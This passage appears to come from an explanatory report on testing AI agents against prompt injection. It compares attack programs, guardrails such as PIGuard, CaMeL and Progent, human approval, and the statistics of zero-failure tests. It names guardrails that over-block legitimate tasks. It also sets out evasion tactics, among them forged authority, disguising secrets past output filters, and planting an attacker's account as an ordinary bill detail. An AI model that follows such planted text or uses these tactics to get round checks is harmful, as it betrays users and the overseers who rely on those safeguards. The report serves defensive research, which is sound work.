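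The table compares both searches with two other attackers on Qwen3.6-35B. Climbing the Hill (CtH) is a model trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly resistant targets. PIMiner builds a library of strategies before it attacks. A technique counts as covered if it appears in at least one successful injection.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques covered, of 34 | Techniques covered in 98 successes |
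|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 10.4% | 5 | 5.0 |
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the template | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 |
| AutoPI, full sweep of the list | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |
| AutoPI, one try per sub-technique | 24.4% | 26 | 21.3 |

CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full sweep but covered ten fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successful injections claimed authority, and about as many presented the attacker's goal as a step in the user's task. AutoPI showed the same trade-off when it rewrote the template. That search found all 20 of its techniques within 100 attempts per scenario, while the sweep found 24 in as many attempts and seven more later. The template itself had the lowest success rate and covered the fewest techniques, so a low success rate doesn't guarantee variety.

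The success rates and the technique counts come from runs with different computing limits. For the success rates, Damianakis and Psounis limited each attacker to the computing AutoPI's full sweep used, including any training. For the technique counts, they let every attacker run for as long as their resources allowed, which gave CtH and PIMiner 100 attempts per scenario instead of 41 and 32. The extra attempts could only have helped the other attackers cover more techniques, so they don't explain AutoPI's lead.

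An attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique. The last column corrects for this by giving the average number of techniques in repeated draws of 98 successes from each attacker. This correction shrinks AutoPI's lead over PIMiner from nine techniques to 2.5. When the researchers left out the scenarios that the template had broken and compared 132 successes per attacker, AutoPI led by 5.2 techniques (26.0 to 20.8).

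A more serious objection is that AutoPI's coverage score is circular, because AutoPI writes its attacks from the same list used to calculate the score. To address this, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label every successful injection three times without knowing which attacker had written it. Claude found the intended technique in 78% of the successful injections from AutoPI's sweep, so the labels were not just a copy of AutoPI's instructions.

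They also measured variety without the list. They removed the attacker's goal from each injection, converted the remaining text into numbers that represent its meaning or style, and calculated how far apart the injections were. The injections from AutoPI's sweep and PIMiner were almost equally varied under one conversion model, and PIMiner's were more varied under another. On the scenarios that the template hadn't broken, AutoPI's were more varied under both models. AutoPI covered more of the techniques on its authors' list, but the evidence that its attacks were more varied in general is weaker.

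Every technique in a successful injection is also counted as successful, even if only one of them caused the success. This probably favoured the other attackers, whose injections had five or six sub-technique labels on average, compared with 2.1 for AutoPI's sweep. Together, AutoPI's sweep and the other attackers succeeded at least once with each of the 34 techniques. A company that defended Qwen against only the few techniques CtH relied on would therefore have left it open to many others.

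Using more varied attacks broke few additional scenarios. Adding the full sweep's successes to those from rewriting the template raised the total from 68.2% to 70.6% of the 949 scenarios, or about 23 more. So if the company only wants to know which harmful goals an attacker could achieve, it can learn nearly as much from the narrow search. The broad search is more useful when the company starts repairing the assistant, because it shows which other techniques a repair has to stop.

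### When almost nothing works

Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more resistant target, adaptive search added little of either kind. The template broke 4 of 97 scenarios, CtH and PIMiner broke 5, and AutoPI broke 6. Damianakis and Psounis describe AutoPI's success rate as 20% to 50% higher than those of the other adaptive attackers, a difference of one or two scenarios. AutoPI's sweep ran the agent about 44,500 times and got two more successes than the template got in 97 runs.

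AutoPI's successes covered nine techniques and the template's covered five, but these counts could easily change because they are based on so few successes. Another adaptive attacker, AutoDojo, broke 4 of the 57 scenarios it could run, each time with the same text, which only stated the attacker's goal. The template also broke 4 of those 57.

A single text written in advance could expose most of the weaknesses that the adaptive attackers found in Haiku 5.5. This is good evidence for starting with a fixed test, which takes little effort to run. It doesn't show that Haiku 5.5 has almost no other weaknesses, because AutoPI used Qwen3.6-35B to write its attacks, and a stronger model might have found more.

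The template also had an advantage on AgentDojo because the benchmark's developers had written it for those tasks. When Damianakis and Psounis used the same text against Qwen on IPI Arena, another set of agent scenarios, it broke none of the 41. AutoPI's sweep broke 14, CtH broke 15 and PIMiner broke 16. A fixed test that finds nearly everything on one set of tasks can therefore miss every vulnerability on another.

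### ASPIRE and the choice between exploring and exploiting

Coverage of techniques doesn't measure which tools an attack uses or what harm it does. ASPIRE, the Google program that He and colleagues compared with VeriGrey, searches for techniques, tools and harms together. It first lists the places where an outsider could leave text and the tools that could cause harm. It then proposes combinations of a harmful consequence, an injection method and a place for the text. For each combination, it writes the planted text and an innocent request that will lead the agent to read it. A combination counts as one vulnerability if at least one test of it succeeds.

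Two models choose what to test. The "explore expert" looks for consequences, places and paths that earlier tests have not covered. The "exploit expert" tries to turn near misses into successful attacks and checks whether a successful attack also works elsewhere. He and colleagues ran each expert alone and then the two together, with Gemini 3.7 Flash as both the attacker and the model behind the target agent.

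| Search | Share of tests that succeeded | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Explore expert only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Exploit expert only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Both experts | 52.4% | 96 |

If the company chose between the two experts by success rate, it would pick the one that found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. But part of this gap was built into the experiment, because the exploit expert working alone could use only the ideas from ASPIRE's initial survey. The combined search did best on both measures, so variety doesn't have to come at the expense of success. (If each expert kept its usual limit of eight tests per round, the pair also had twice as many chances to find vulnerabilities.)

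ASPIRE's count can't be compared with AutoPI's. Suppose a false claim of approval works on the office assistant whether it appears in an email, a customer note or a shared document, and in each case can make the assistant either send a file or delete one. ASPIRE would count six vulnerabilities, while PIAtlas would count one technique.

Two attackers with nearly the same success rate can also find very different harms. He and colleagues measured how evenly the vulnerabilities were spread over *K* types of consequence with

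−(Σ pₖ ln pₖ) / ln *K*,

where pₖ is the share of vulnerabilities that belong to type *k*. The result is 1 if all the types are equally common and 0 if there is only one. When GPT-5.6 Luna ran ASPIRE's attacks on AgentDojo, 25.9% of tests succeeded and the vulnerabilities it found scored 0.874 for spread. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 26.5% of tests succeeded but the score was only 0.593. For comparison, if there were four types of harm, a split of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% would score 0.87, and a split of 75%, 15%, 5% and 5% would score 0.58. The two models' scores for the spread of injection methods were almost identical, so a tester who looked only at methods would have missed the difference.

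ASPIRE's tests of guardrails show the same disagreement between measures. The filter PIGuard lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON lowered it only to 51.0%. But MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities and PIGuard removed 12.5%, according to Damianakis and Psounis. A company's choice between the two could therefore depend on which measure it used. Neither guardrail reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

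### Training a defence on the attacks

Developers can use successful attacks to train a model to resist injection. If the attacks are all alike, the model may learn to resist only that kind. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested this with two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith. (The lead author is not the He who led the work on ASPIRE.)

The researchers trained both attackers on 560 scenarios from AgentDyn, a benchmark similar to AgentDojo, with the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B as the target. PISmith broke 68.75% of the scenarios at least once and produced 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B to resist PISmith's injections and another to resist RL-Hammer's.

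The comparison used 40 AgentDojo tasks and three attacks that neither copy had been trained on. One was a fixed attack that imitates the format of a conversation, and the other two were adaptive searches, including TAP. The score was the success rate of whichever attack did best. Although PISmith had succeeded more often as an attacker than RL-Hammer, training on its injections produced the weaker defence. The copy trained on them carried out the attacker's goal in 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

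With only 40 tasks, a gap of eight could be luck. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different training method and with another model, Llama 3.1 8B. PISmith's injections produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but the two defences differed by at most two tasks in every comparison except the one above. These results show that more successful attacks don't guarantee a better defence, but they don't establish that PISmith's attacks are generally worse for training.

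He and colleagues suspected that both attackers kept reusing a few strategies. To check, they had a model describe the strategies in each attacker's successful injections, then rate from 0 to 1 how well those strategies explained the unseen fixed attack. If an attacker had kept discovering useful strategies, its rating should have risen during training. RL-Hammer's rating stopped rising at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, while PISmith's stagnated or fell from early in training.

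Training for both attackers already encouraged some variety in their output. RL-Hammer's developers had tried rewarding injections that differed in wording or meaning, but the attacker earned the rewards by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. *PISmith* describes a bonus for less predictable wording, meant to keep the attacker experimenting while successes are rare. The bonus shrinks once attacks start to work, which is when an attacker is most likely to settle on one strategy.

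PIPETTE's own attacker receives a bonus for each successful injection, equal to 1 minus the rating of how fully known strategies explain it. The bonus is zero if they explain the injection completely and 0.75 if they explain only a quarter of it. The program regularly adds new strategies to the known ones, so the attacker can't keep earning a bonus for the same discovery. PIPETTE's rating for explaining the unseen attack eventually reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B.

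This attacker also broke the most scenarios in training, 70.54%, and produced the best defence in all four comparisons. The training method that had given 19 and 11 hijacked tasks gave 8 with this attacker's injections. The attacker supplied the most training examples, 8,299, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. But quantity alone can't explain why RL-Hammer's smaller set produced a better defence than PISmith's.

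Damianakis and Psounis describe a related experiment in which a model was trained on additional machine-written attacks, most of which followed two templates. The success rate of an unseen kind of attack then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Companies that add each attack they find to a guardrail's training data could make the same mistake.

### What personas add to coverage

PIAtlas offers a way to measure how much the tactics of Martin, Victor and Nina overlap. The table shows how someone might label them.

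| Tactic | Likely technique | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Martin asks for the records outright | Plain command | The instruction itself |
| Martin says his manager approved the request | Authority claim | The reason to comply |
| Martin says the request is part of a handover | Pretext | The reason to comply |
| Victor poses as an administrator | Authority claim | The reason to comply |
| Nina anxiously says the manager told her to get the file | Authority claim, emotional appeal | The reason to comply |

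On this reading, the three personas use four of the 34 techniques, in two of the six classes. An angry customer and a desperate colleague might add threats or urgency, but they would still be trying to give the assistant reasons to comply. Even a large set of personas limited to those two classes could cover at most 14 of the 34 techniques. No persona would disguise an instruction from a filter or make it look like a system message unless the tester wrote that into its profile.

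However, personas may cover the most productive techniques. Claims of authority appeared in almost all of CtH's successes, and CtH broke more of the Qwen scenarios than any other attacker. A company with time for only a few tests could reasonably start with Martin.

Published studies don't settle how much variety personas add, since Deng and colleagues' diversity score measured only wording. But the strategy cards were important in Morasso and colleagues' tests, which suggests that testers should choose the technique first and then find a character who would plausibly use it. Martin, for instance, could format his customer note to look like a system message while keeping the same job and motive.

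A company could check how varied its cast of personas is by adapting the labelling procedure that Damianakis and Psounis used for AutoPI. It would remove the persona's name and description from each script and give a model the remaining text along with definitions of the 34 techniques. The model would list every technique it found and quote the words that showed it. The company would run this in three separate sessions and accept any technique found in at least two. Ten personas with ten fixed lines each would need only 300 short calls. If an LLM plays the personas, the company has to label the actual conversations, because the LLM may use techniques that aren't in the profile or leave out ones that are.

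The labels would contain some errors. In AutoPI's study, the three sessions' lists of techniques overlapped by 90% on average. The provider's safety filter blocked 5.2% of the calls, so the researchers had to exclude some texts. A person should therefore check a sample of the labels, particularly any technique that appears only once.

The company should report which techniques its personas tried and which succeeded. A set of personas that never broke the assistant would score zero on AutoPI's measure, however many techniques it used. To compare the personas with an adaptive search, the company should draw the same number of attacks from each, as Damianakis and Psounis did with their 98 successes.

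Labels can also help test whether the speaker matters apart from the tactic. Suppose Victor and two other personas all rely on a claim of authority, and each has 20 conversations with the assistant. If they succeed 4, 5 and 3 times, they are probably duplicates, and the company could replace two of them. If they succeed 0, 2 and 14 times, the assistant is responding to something about the characters or their wording that the label doesn't capture. The company could find out which by giving all three the same wording and changing only their stated identity.

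The count would miss some of what personas do well. PIAtlas labels each message separately and treats the order of messages as part of the delivery, so Martin's plan to ask for the records one at a time would add nothing to the count. PIAtlas also can't label an accident like the misdirected Miller contract, because there is no attack text to classify.

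## How the answer changes with the type of guardrail

A claim of authority can work on a model because the model reads it and may act on it. It can't work on a program that checks only the recipient's address. If that program blocks all email to addresses outside the company, Martin can tell any story he likes and the customer's file still won't go out by email. The value of a scripted persona therefore depends on the guardrail it meets. For the office assistant, the division looks roughly like this:

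| Guardrail | What a persona can reveal | What needs an adaptive search | What needs a study of permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Whether the assistant gives in to ordinary pressure | Wordings the instruction doesn't cover | Dangers that no instruction mentions |
| Trained resistance | Weakness to familiar tricks | Weaknesses specific to the model | What the assistant could do once fooled |
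| Input and output filters | Harmless messages that the filter blocks | Disguises that the filter misses | Text that never passes through the filter |
| Permission and information-flow rules | Legitimate requests that the rules refuse | Mistakes in the code that checks each call | Harm that the rules allow |
| Human approval | Whether the assistant asks when it should | Requests that look harmless to the approver | Actions that need no approval |

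### AutoDojo

*AutoDojo* (2026) compares how ten published defences perform against one fixed attack text and one adaptive attacker. The researchers ran 389 AgentDojo cases from the banking, Slack and travel settings on five main target models. They left out the office workspace, where agents often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's.

The attacker, also called AutoDojo, starts for each goal with AgentDojo's template and injections written by two other attack programs. In each of six rounds, a model receives the document that will carry the attack and the five best attempts so far, with the number of times each succeeded. It gets no information about the agent's tool calls or the defence. It guesses what kind of defence it faces and writes a new injection, usually by changing one element of a good attempt, combining two attempts, or imitating the style of the document.

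The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Defence | How it works | Success of template | Success of AutoDojo | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Tells the model to ignore instructions in outside text | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
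| PromptGuard | Deletes suspicious sentences | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Deletes suspicious sentences | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Protect AI | Deletes suspicious sentences | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Has a model delete instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | Restricts tools and their arguments | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Plans the tool calls, then has a model check each step | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
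| CaMeL | Checks where each argument came from | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | Checks where sensitive arguments came from | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

PIGuard looked perfect against the template but failed in more than a quarter of cases against AutoDojo. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The template attack put an obvious order to the agent in the bill, and PIGuard deleted most of it. AutoDojo wrote the attacker's account into the bill as if it were an ordinary payment detail. PIGuard found no sentence that looked like an instruction, and the agent paid the attacker.

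AutoDojo did worse than the template against several weak defences because the researchers required it to write something new. A real attacker could use whichever text worked better. GPT-4o-mini is also an old and easily fooled model. Against PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded in 10.5% of cases with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 0.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku resisted nearly everything even without a defence, so testing the ten defences on it shows little about how well they work.

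AutoDojo's success also depended on how much the user's request left to outside text. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified everything, such as a change to a particular address, and in 31.1% where the user had left a detail to a document, such as the amount of a bill. It succeeded in 54.2% where the user had left the action itself to outside text, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, but that figure is 13 of 24 cases and covers only four user tasks. On a second benchmark, *AutoDojo* reports the same pattern in two of three settings.

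Progent, DRIFT and ROPE stayed below 11% for all three kinds of request. When the user had delegated the action, Progent and DRIFT often allowed only tools for reading information, so planted text had nothing harmful to trigger, but this restriction could also stop the agent from completing the user's to-do list. A company should therefore vary the honest employee's request as well as the attack. A customer note that does nothing when the employee asks for a delivery date might succeed when the employee asks the assistant to "deal with" the notes.

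### Instructions in the prompt and trained resistance

Personas should be most useful against guardrails that depend on the model's judgement, but even there they can miss a serious weakness. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested an agent that summarised web pages and held a secret code, which it was told to send only to one trusted address. The tests began with ten openly suspicious kinds of page, including one that used urgency and a supposed IT audit, much as Victor might. None of them got GPT-4o to leak the code. The audit page also failed every time on two weaker models that other pages had fooled.

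Rahman and Kim then wrote seven pages designed to cause the same leak, but these pages presented it as a routine technical step or made the attacker's address resemble the trusted one. On GPT-4o, two of the seven caused the leak in all 20 trials and two never did. A tester who relied on Victor would have seen no leaks and missed this weakness.

These attacks were fixed texts, so an attacker could carry them out without adapting. Rahman and Kim reworded one successful idea five ways, and an attacker who tried three of those rewordings had about a 96% chance that at least one would work. Finding a new idea that worked was harder. Rahman and Kim wrote 13 more pages around new technical pretexts, and none worked in 130 trials. A tester who already knows a productive technique can put it in a script, but one who doesn't may need to search for it.

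Lists of techniques can have the same gap. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) compared four ways of presenting an injection, including an appeal to authority and a persona, but left out injections that look like structured data or like a continuation of the user's task.

The instruction to protect the code made little difference. The seven reworded pages and the original succeeded in 31.9% of trials with the instruction and 38.1% without it, a gap that could be due to chance. A longer instruction that listed forbidden actions and banned sending the code "in any form" stopped all 120 attempts. When Rahman and Kim removed that phrase but kept the list, attacks succeeded in 48.8% of trials. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, an added instruction also worked against only some attacks, stopping forged authority but not password leaks.

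A standard injection worked on the original Llama 3.1 8B in all 20 trials and never worked on SecAlign, a version trained to resist injection. But the training showed no sign of protecting against the reworded pages, which succeeded in 32.5% of trials against SecAlign and 21.2% against the original model. That difference is within the variation between runs, so it doesn't show that the training did harm. SecAlign's developers had trained it on text tasks, not on tool use, and its resistance apparently didn't carry over.

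Such guardrails look even weaker against a persistent attacker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed.

### Input and output filters

An input filter can do well when its developers know what to look for. Rahman and Kim had GPT-4o-mini check each page for instructions to disclose, encode or transmit a secret. This filter caught the reworded attacks in all 80 trials and raised no false alarms on clean pages. But the researchers had written it with these attacks in mind, so it might do worse against an attack they hadn't anticipated.

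Feedback about a filter doesn't always help an attacker. When *AutoDojo* gave its attacker PIGuard's scores and the reason each attempt had failed, the attacker's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker concentrated on getting past the filter, and its injections became less persuasive to the agent.

Reading a defence's code may be more useful. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports tests in which coding assistants such as Claude Code read the code of Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT, found hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks to exploit them. This raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. The company's own testers have the code, so they could try this on the office assistant before release. Martin's script can't exploit a hidden check unless the tester knows about it.

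Output filters examine what the agent is about to send. Rahman and Kim's simplest version blocked any message to an untrusted address that contained the secret code. When planted text told GPT-4o to disguise the code first, attacks succeeded in 50.0% of trials, compared with 56.7% without the filter. They then changed the filter to undo the disguises they had used, and the success rate fell to zero, but one disguise they hadn't prepared for worked every time.

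An output filter in ordinary code did much better in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, letting no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter can therefore withstand a long search for a successful attack, but another filter might recognise fewer disguised forms of a secret. If Martin asks for a record in the chat, he tests only whether the filter recognises it in plain form.

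### Rules outside the model

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, is designed to make the wording of an attack irrelevant. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to email a customer their delivery date. A planning model writes a short program from that request alone. The program finds the customer's email address in the company's records, looks up the order and sends the date. A separate reading model extracts the date from the order notes, but it can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against a policy.

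If the notes contain a hidden instruction, the planning model never processes it and the reading model can't act on it. If the notes supply a stranger's address, the policy can reject the email because the address came from an untrusted source. Rewording the instruction doesn't change this, because it still comes from the notes.

The FIDES system labels data by how trustworthy and confidential it is, and checks those labels before a tool call. Progent, a related system, has a model write rules for the tools and arguments that the user's task needs, and ordinary code enforces those rules. Progent doesn't track where an argument came from.

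In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues warned in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that most of the evidence for out-of-band defences came from fixed sets of attacks. Filters and trained models had also looked strong against fixed sets until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. Progent's developers had tried some adaptive attacks, but nobody had independently tested the whole class of out-of-band defences this way.

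Narisetty and colleagues proposed a test with an adaptive attacker who would know the policy and could revise attacks against the running system, forge the apparent source of data, persuade the user to approve an action, or leak information indirectly through the system's behaviour. Testers would report the attack success rate, the tasks completed, the number of approval requests and the extra computing.

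A small test of Progent used the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B and eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings. AgentDojo's template attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack designed to make Progent's rule-writing model permit a harmful tool call succeeded in only 2.6% of cases. These figures are averages over three runs, and the results varied little between runs.

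This is weaker evidence than the word "adaptive" suggests. The attack targeted Progent but was a single hand-written template that didn't change in response to failures. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its mild wording also made the agent less likely to obey it. No attack succeeded in the workspace setting even without Progent, so the comparison depends on the banking and Slack results. AutoDojo, which did revise its attacks, offers better support for Progent. Its attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the template.

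Rules can also fail because of mistakes in the code that enforces them. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested 33 harmful variations on tool calls, such as adding a recipient or using a look-alike web address. A list of permitted tools let through 27, simple checks on the arguments 18, more careful checks 6, and rules tied to the user's task only 1.

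In a test that combined real checking code with a simulated model, the simple and careful checks each let through 15% of attacks when the attacker didn't vary the arguments. When the attacker could try different arguments over 25 attempts, the simple check let through 85% and the careful check 31%. Fuzzing is therefore useful even for testing a rule that ignores wording, as long as it changes the arguments and not just the message around them.

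### Harm that the rules allow

Some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted information. When a user asks it to pay a bill, the account number has to come from the bill, so a strict rule would block every such payment and a looser one might let the agent pay a criminal. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) compares the attacks that CaMeL, FIDES and two other systems failed to stop. The same few cases recurred, including a payment directed by a document, which suggests a limit of information-flow rules in general rather than a fault in any one system.

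An attacker can also use a permitted tool but change a sensitive argument, a problem that *ToolFence* (2026) calls within-tool hijacking. Stricter rules on arguments can prevent many of these attacks but can't determine whether a permitted message is true. In the simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, an attacker with full control of the model still caused an unauthorised effect in 23% of cases despite the task-specific rules. The researchers rated none of these effects as severe, but they based severity on the tool used and not on the content. The successful attacks wrote false information into permitted reports or put a phishing link in a permitted email.

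Harm can also build up over several permitted steps, as in STAC's chains of tool calls. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but a planted note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are acceptable, but the file contains what the user wanted to keep private. Their program records how each file was made, and it caught 89.2% of 120 violations. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, which makes it hard to express rules about a whole run.

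Persuasion by Martin would not show the company whether its rules allow such a sequence, so testers have to look for one with an attack tree or a map of the tools. Martin is useful afterwards, for trying the sequence with realistic data.

### Blocking legitimate work

A guardrail can also fail by stopping the agent from doing its job. PIGuard cut the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 66.7% to 43.9%, partly because it deleted harmless text that the agent needed. Progent barely lowered task completion on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn, AutoDojo's second benchmark, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 46.7% to 6.7%. ROPE lowered it only to 43.3%.

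A test suite made up only of attacks would count a run as a success for the guardrail even if the agent failed to finish the user's task. *MetaPermit* (2026) separates runs in which the agent resisted the attack and finished the user's task from runs in which it completed neither the attacker's task nor the user's. In tests of CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7, 5,581 runs were of the second kind. In 4,706 of them, the agent stopped after at most two tool calls.

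How much a guardrail reduces task completion also depends on the model. Narisetty and colleagues write that CaMeL's developers reported that an agent using OpenAI's o3 completed 84% of AgentDojo tasks without CaMeL and 77% with it. *AutoDojo* reports a fall from 66.7% to 26.3% on GPT-4o-mini. A company can't assume that a guardrail will reduce its own assistant's task completion as little as it did in the developers' tests.

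Scripted personas are good at finding this kind of failure. For every attacker, the company could write an honest counterpart. Martin's might be Sara, who really is taking over a colleague's accounts and has her manager's approval on record. If the assistant refuses both, the guardrail hasn't distinguished a false claim from a true one. A fuzzer or an adaptive attacker wouldn't discover this if it searched only for successful attacks.

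### Human approval

The evidence on human approval is thin, but most of it is discouraging. The largest experiment comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an article announcing that an automated check would replace most approval requests in the company's coding agent. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to use the agent and replaced one ordinary approval request per session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

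Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own code. But actual users approve 97% of such requests, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes similar habits. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined about agents and people's files, and in 80 of them users had let the agent act without asking.

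A better approval screen may help people refuse unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with a conventional screen, and 32.5% with a screen that showed the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions. A screen that also connected the relevant actions and stated their combined effect lowered this to 24.2%, though the improvement over the log could be due to chance. Approvals of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% with the conventional screen to 85.8% with this last one.

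The volunteers caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, even with the conventional screen. The tasks differed, but the volunteers also only had to review requests, half of which were unsafe. An employee who approves the office assistant's emails all day might never see an attack. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a broader study with 303 participants, found that only 8.6% noticed when an attacker had turned an agent against them.

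Asking people for approval less often could help them pay attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. But people may reject a plan because they want something else, so this doesn't show that they would spot an attack.

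None of these experiments let an attacker learn which requests a particular person approves. Aljumaily and colleagues studied persistent attackers only in simulation, with assumed rates of error and fatigue. Even without fatigue, if an approver misses 10% of harmful requests, an attacker who triggers 20 independent requests has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. Aljumaily and colleagues suggest automatically refusing all further requests after a fixed number in one task.

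A model that replaces the person has the same weaknesses as a filter. Anthropic's automated check missed 12% of Apollo Research's attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

Most persona tests leave out the person who gives approval. Automatically approving every request measures the assistant without this guardrail, while refusing every request assumes an approver who never makes a mistake. To test the guardrail, the company could insert a staged request into the normal work of each employee who approves the assistant's emails. The request might come from Martin's customer note and name a plausible outside address. The company would count how many employees refused it, and how many also refused a genuine request from Sara.

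## What a passed test does and does not show

Suppose the company runs 12 personas against the office assistant, including Martin, Victor and Nina, with five new conversations each. None of them gets a customer's file, and the company announces that the assistant is secure against prompt injection and social engineering. The test may have been sound, but the announcement shows false confidence because it also covers attacks through emails and documents, and persistent attackers, which the company didn't test.

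### What zero failures can rule out

Even for the attacks that the company did try, 60 clean runs don't show that the failure rate is zero. If every run independently has the same chance *p* of failing, the chance that *n* runs all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 60 runs the bound is 4.9%, or about 5%. An assistant that failed 5% of the time would still pass all 60 runs in about one test out of 22.

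The company needs about 300 clean runs to lower the bound to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. If one of the 60 runs fails, the bound rises to about 8%. The company can't then fix the weakness, repeat that one conversation and report 60 clean runs, because the other 59 tested the earlier version of the assistant.

### Sixty runs of twelve scripts

The 5% bound does hold for the average success rate of these 12 scripts, as long as each conversation starts afresh. But one script can succeed much more often than the average. If Martin's script worked 45% of the time and the other 11 never worked, the average would be below 4%, and there would still be a 5% chance that all five of his conversations failed.

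The company probably cares more about an attacker it hasn't scripted yet. It learns little about that attacker by repeating Martin's lines, because all five conversations use the same tactics and entry point. In the extreme case, where a script works either every time or never, the company has only 12 independent results, and the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or 22%. Even that is too low, because Martin, Victor and Nina all rely on false claims of authority, so their results aren't fully independent.

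Results for Claude Opus 5 show how much the choice of scenarios can matter. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a test in which the model operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Gray Swan's attacking program, Shade, made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. With no added safeguards and the model reasoning at length before it acted, 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all of them in one scenario. That is about 15 successes, or 7.5% of the attempts in that scenario. A tester who used only the other 13 scenarios would have seen no successes in 2,600 attempts and, using the 3/*n* rule, would have put the attack success rate below 0.12%.

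The bound also applies only to attacks drawn the same way as those in the test. Sixty conversations in the chat window provide no evidence about instructions hidden in an email, just as a fuzzer's species estimates don't cover inputs it can't generate. The company could learn more from the same number of runs by listing combinations of technique, entry point and goal, drawing 60 at random, and running each once. The 5% bound would then apply to the whole list, but not to attacks missing from it.

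### From one attempt to two hundred

A real attacker may keep trying after one failure. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 5% per attempt, that chance is about 64% over 20 attempts.

The formula goes wrong when some scenarios are harder than others. Suppose the company has ten scenarios, one in which attacks work half the time and nine in which they never work. The average success rate is still 5% per attempt, but after 20 attempts at each scenario the attacker will almost certainly have broken one of the ten, or 10%. The correct calculation applies the formula to each scenario separately and then takes the average:

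(1/*m*) Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*k*],

where *m* is the number of scenarios and *pᵢ* is the success rate in scenario *i*. This can never be higher than the result from the average rate alone, and the gap can be very large.

Anthropic has published enough results by attempt count to check this. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model it has since replaced several times, includes a computer-use test with Shade. A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model. Without added safeguards and with extended reasoning, the attack success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200. The table compares these results, and those from two of Gray Swan's fixed benchmarks, with the simple formula. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from the Opus 5 system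 card.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
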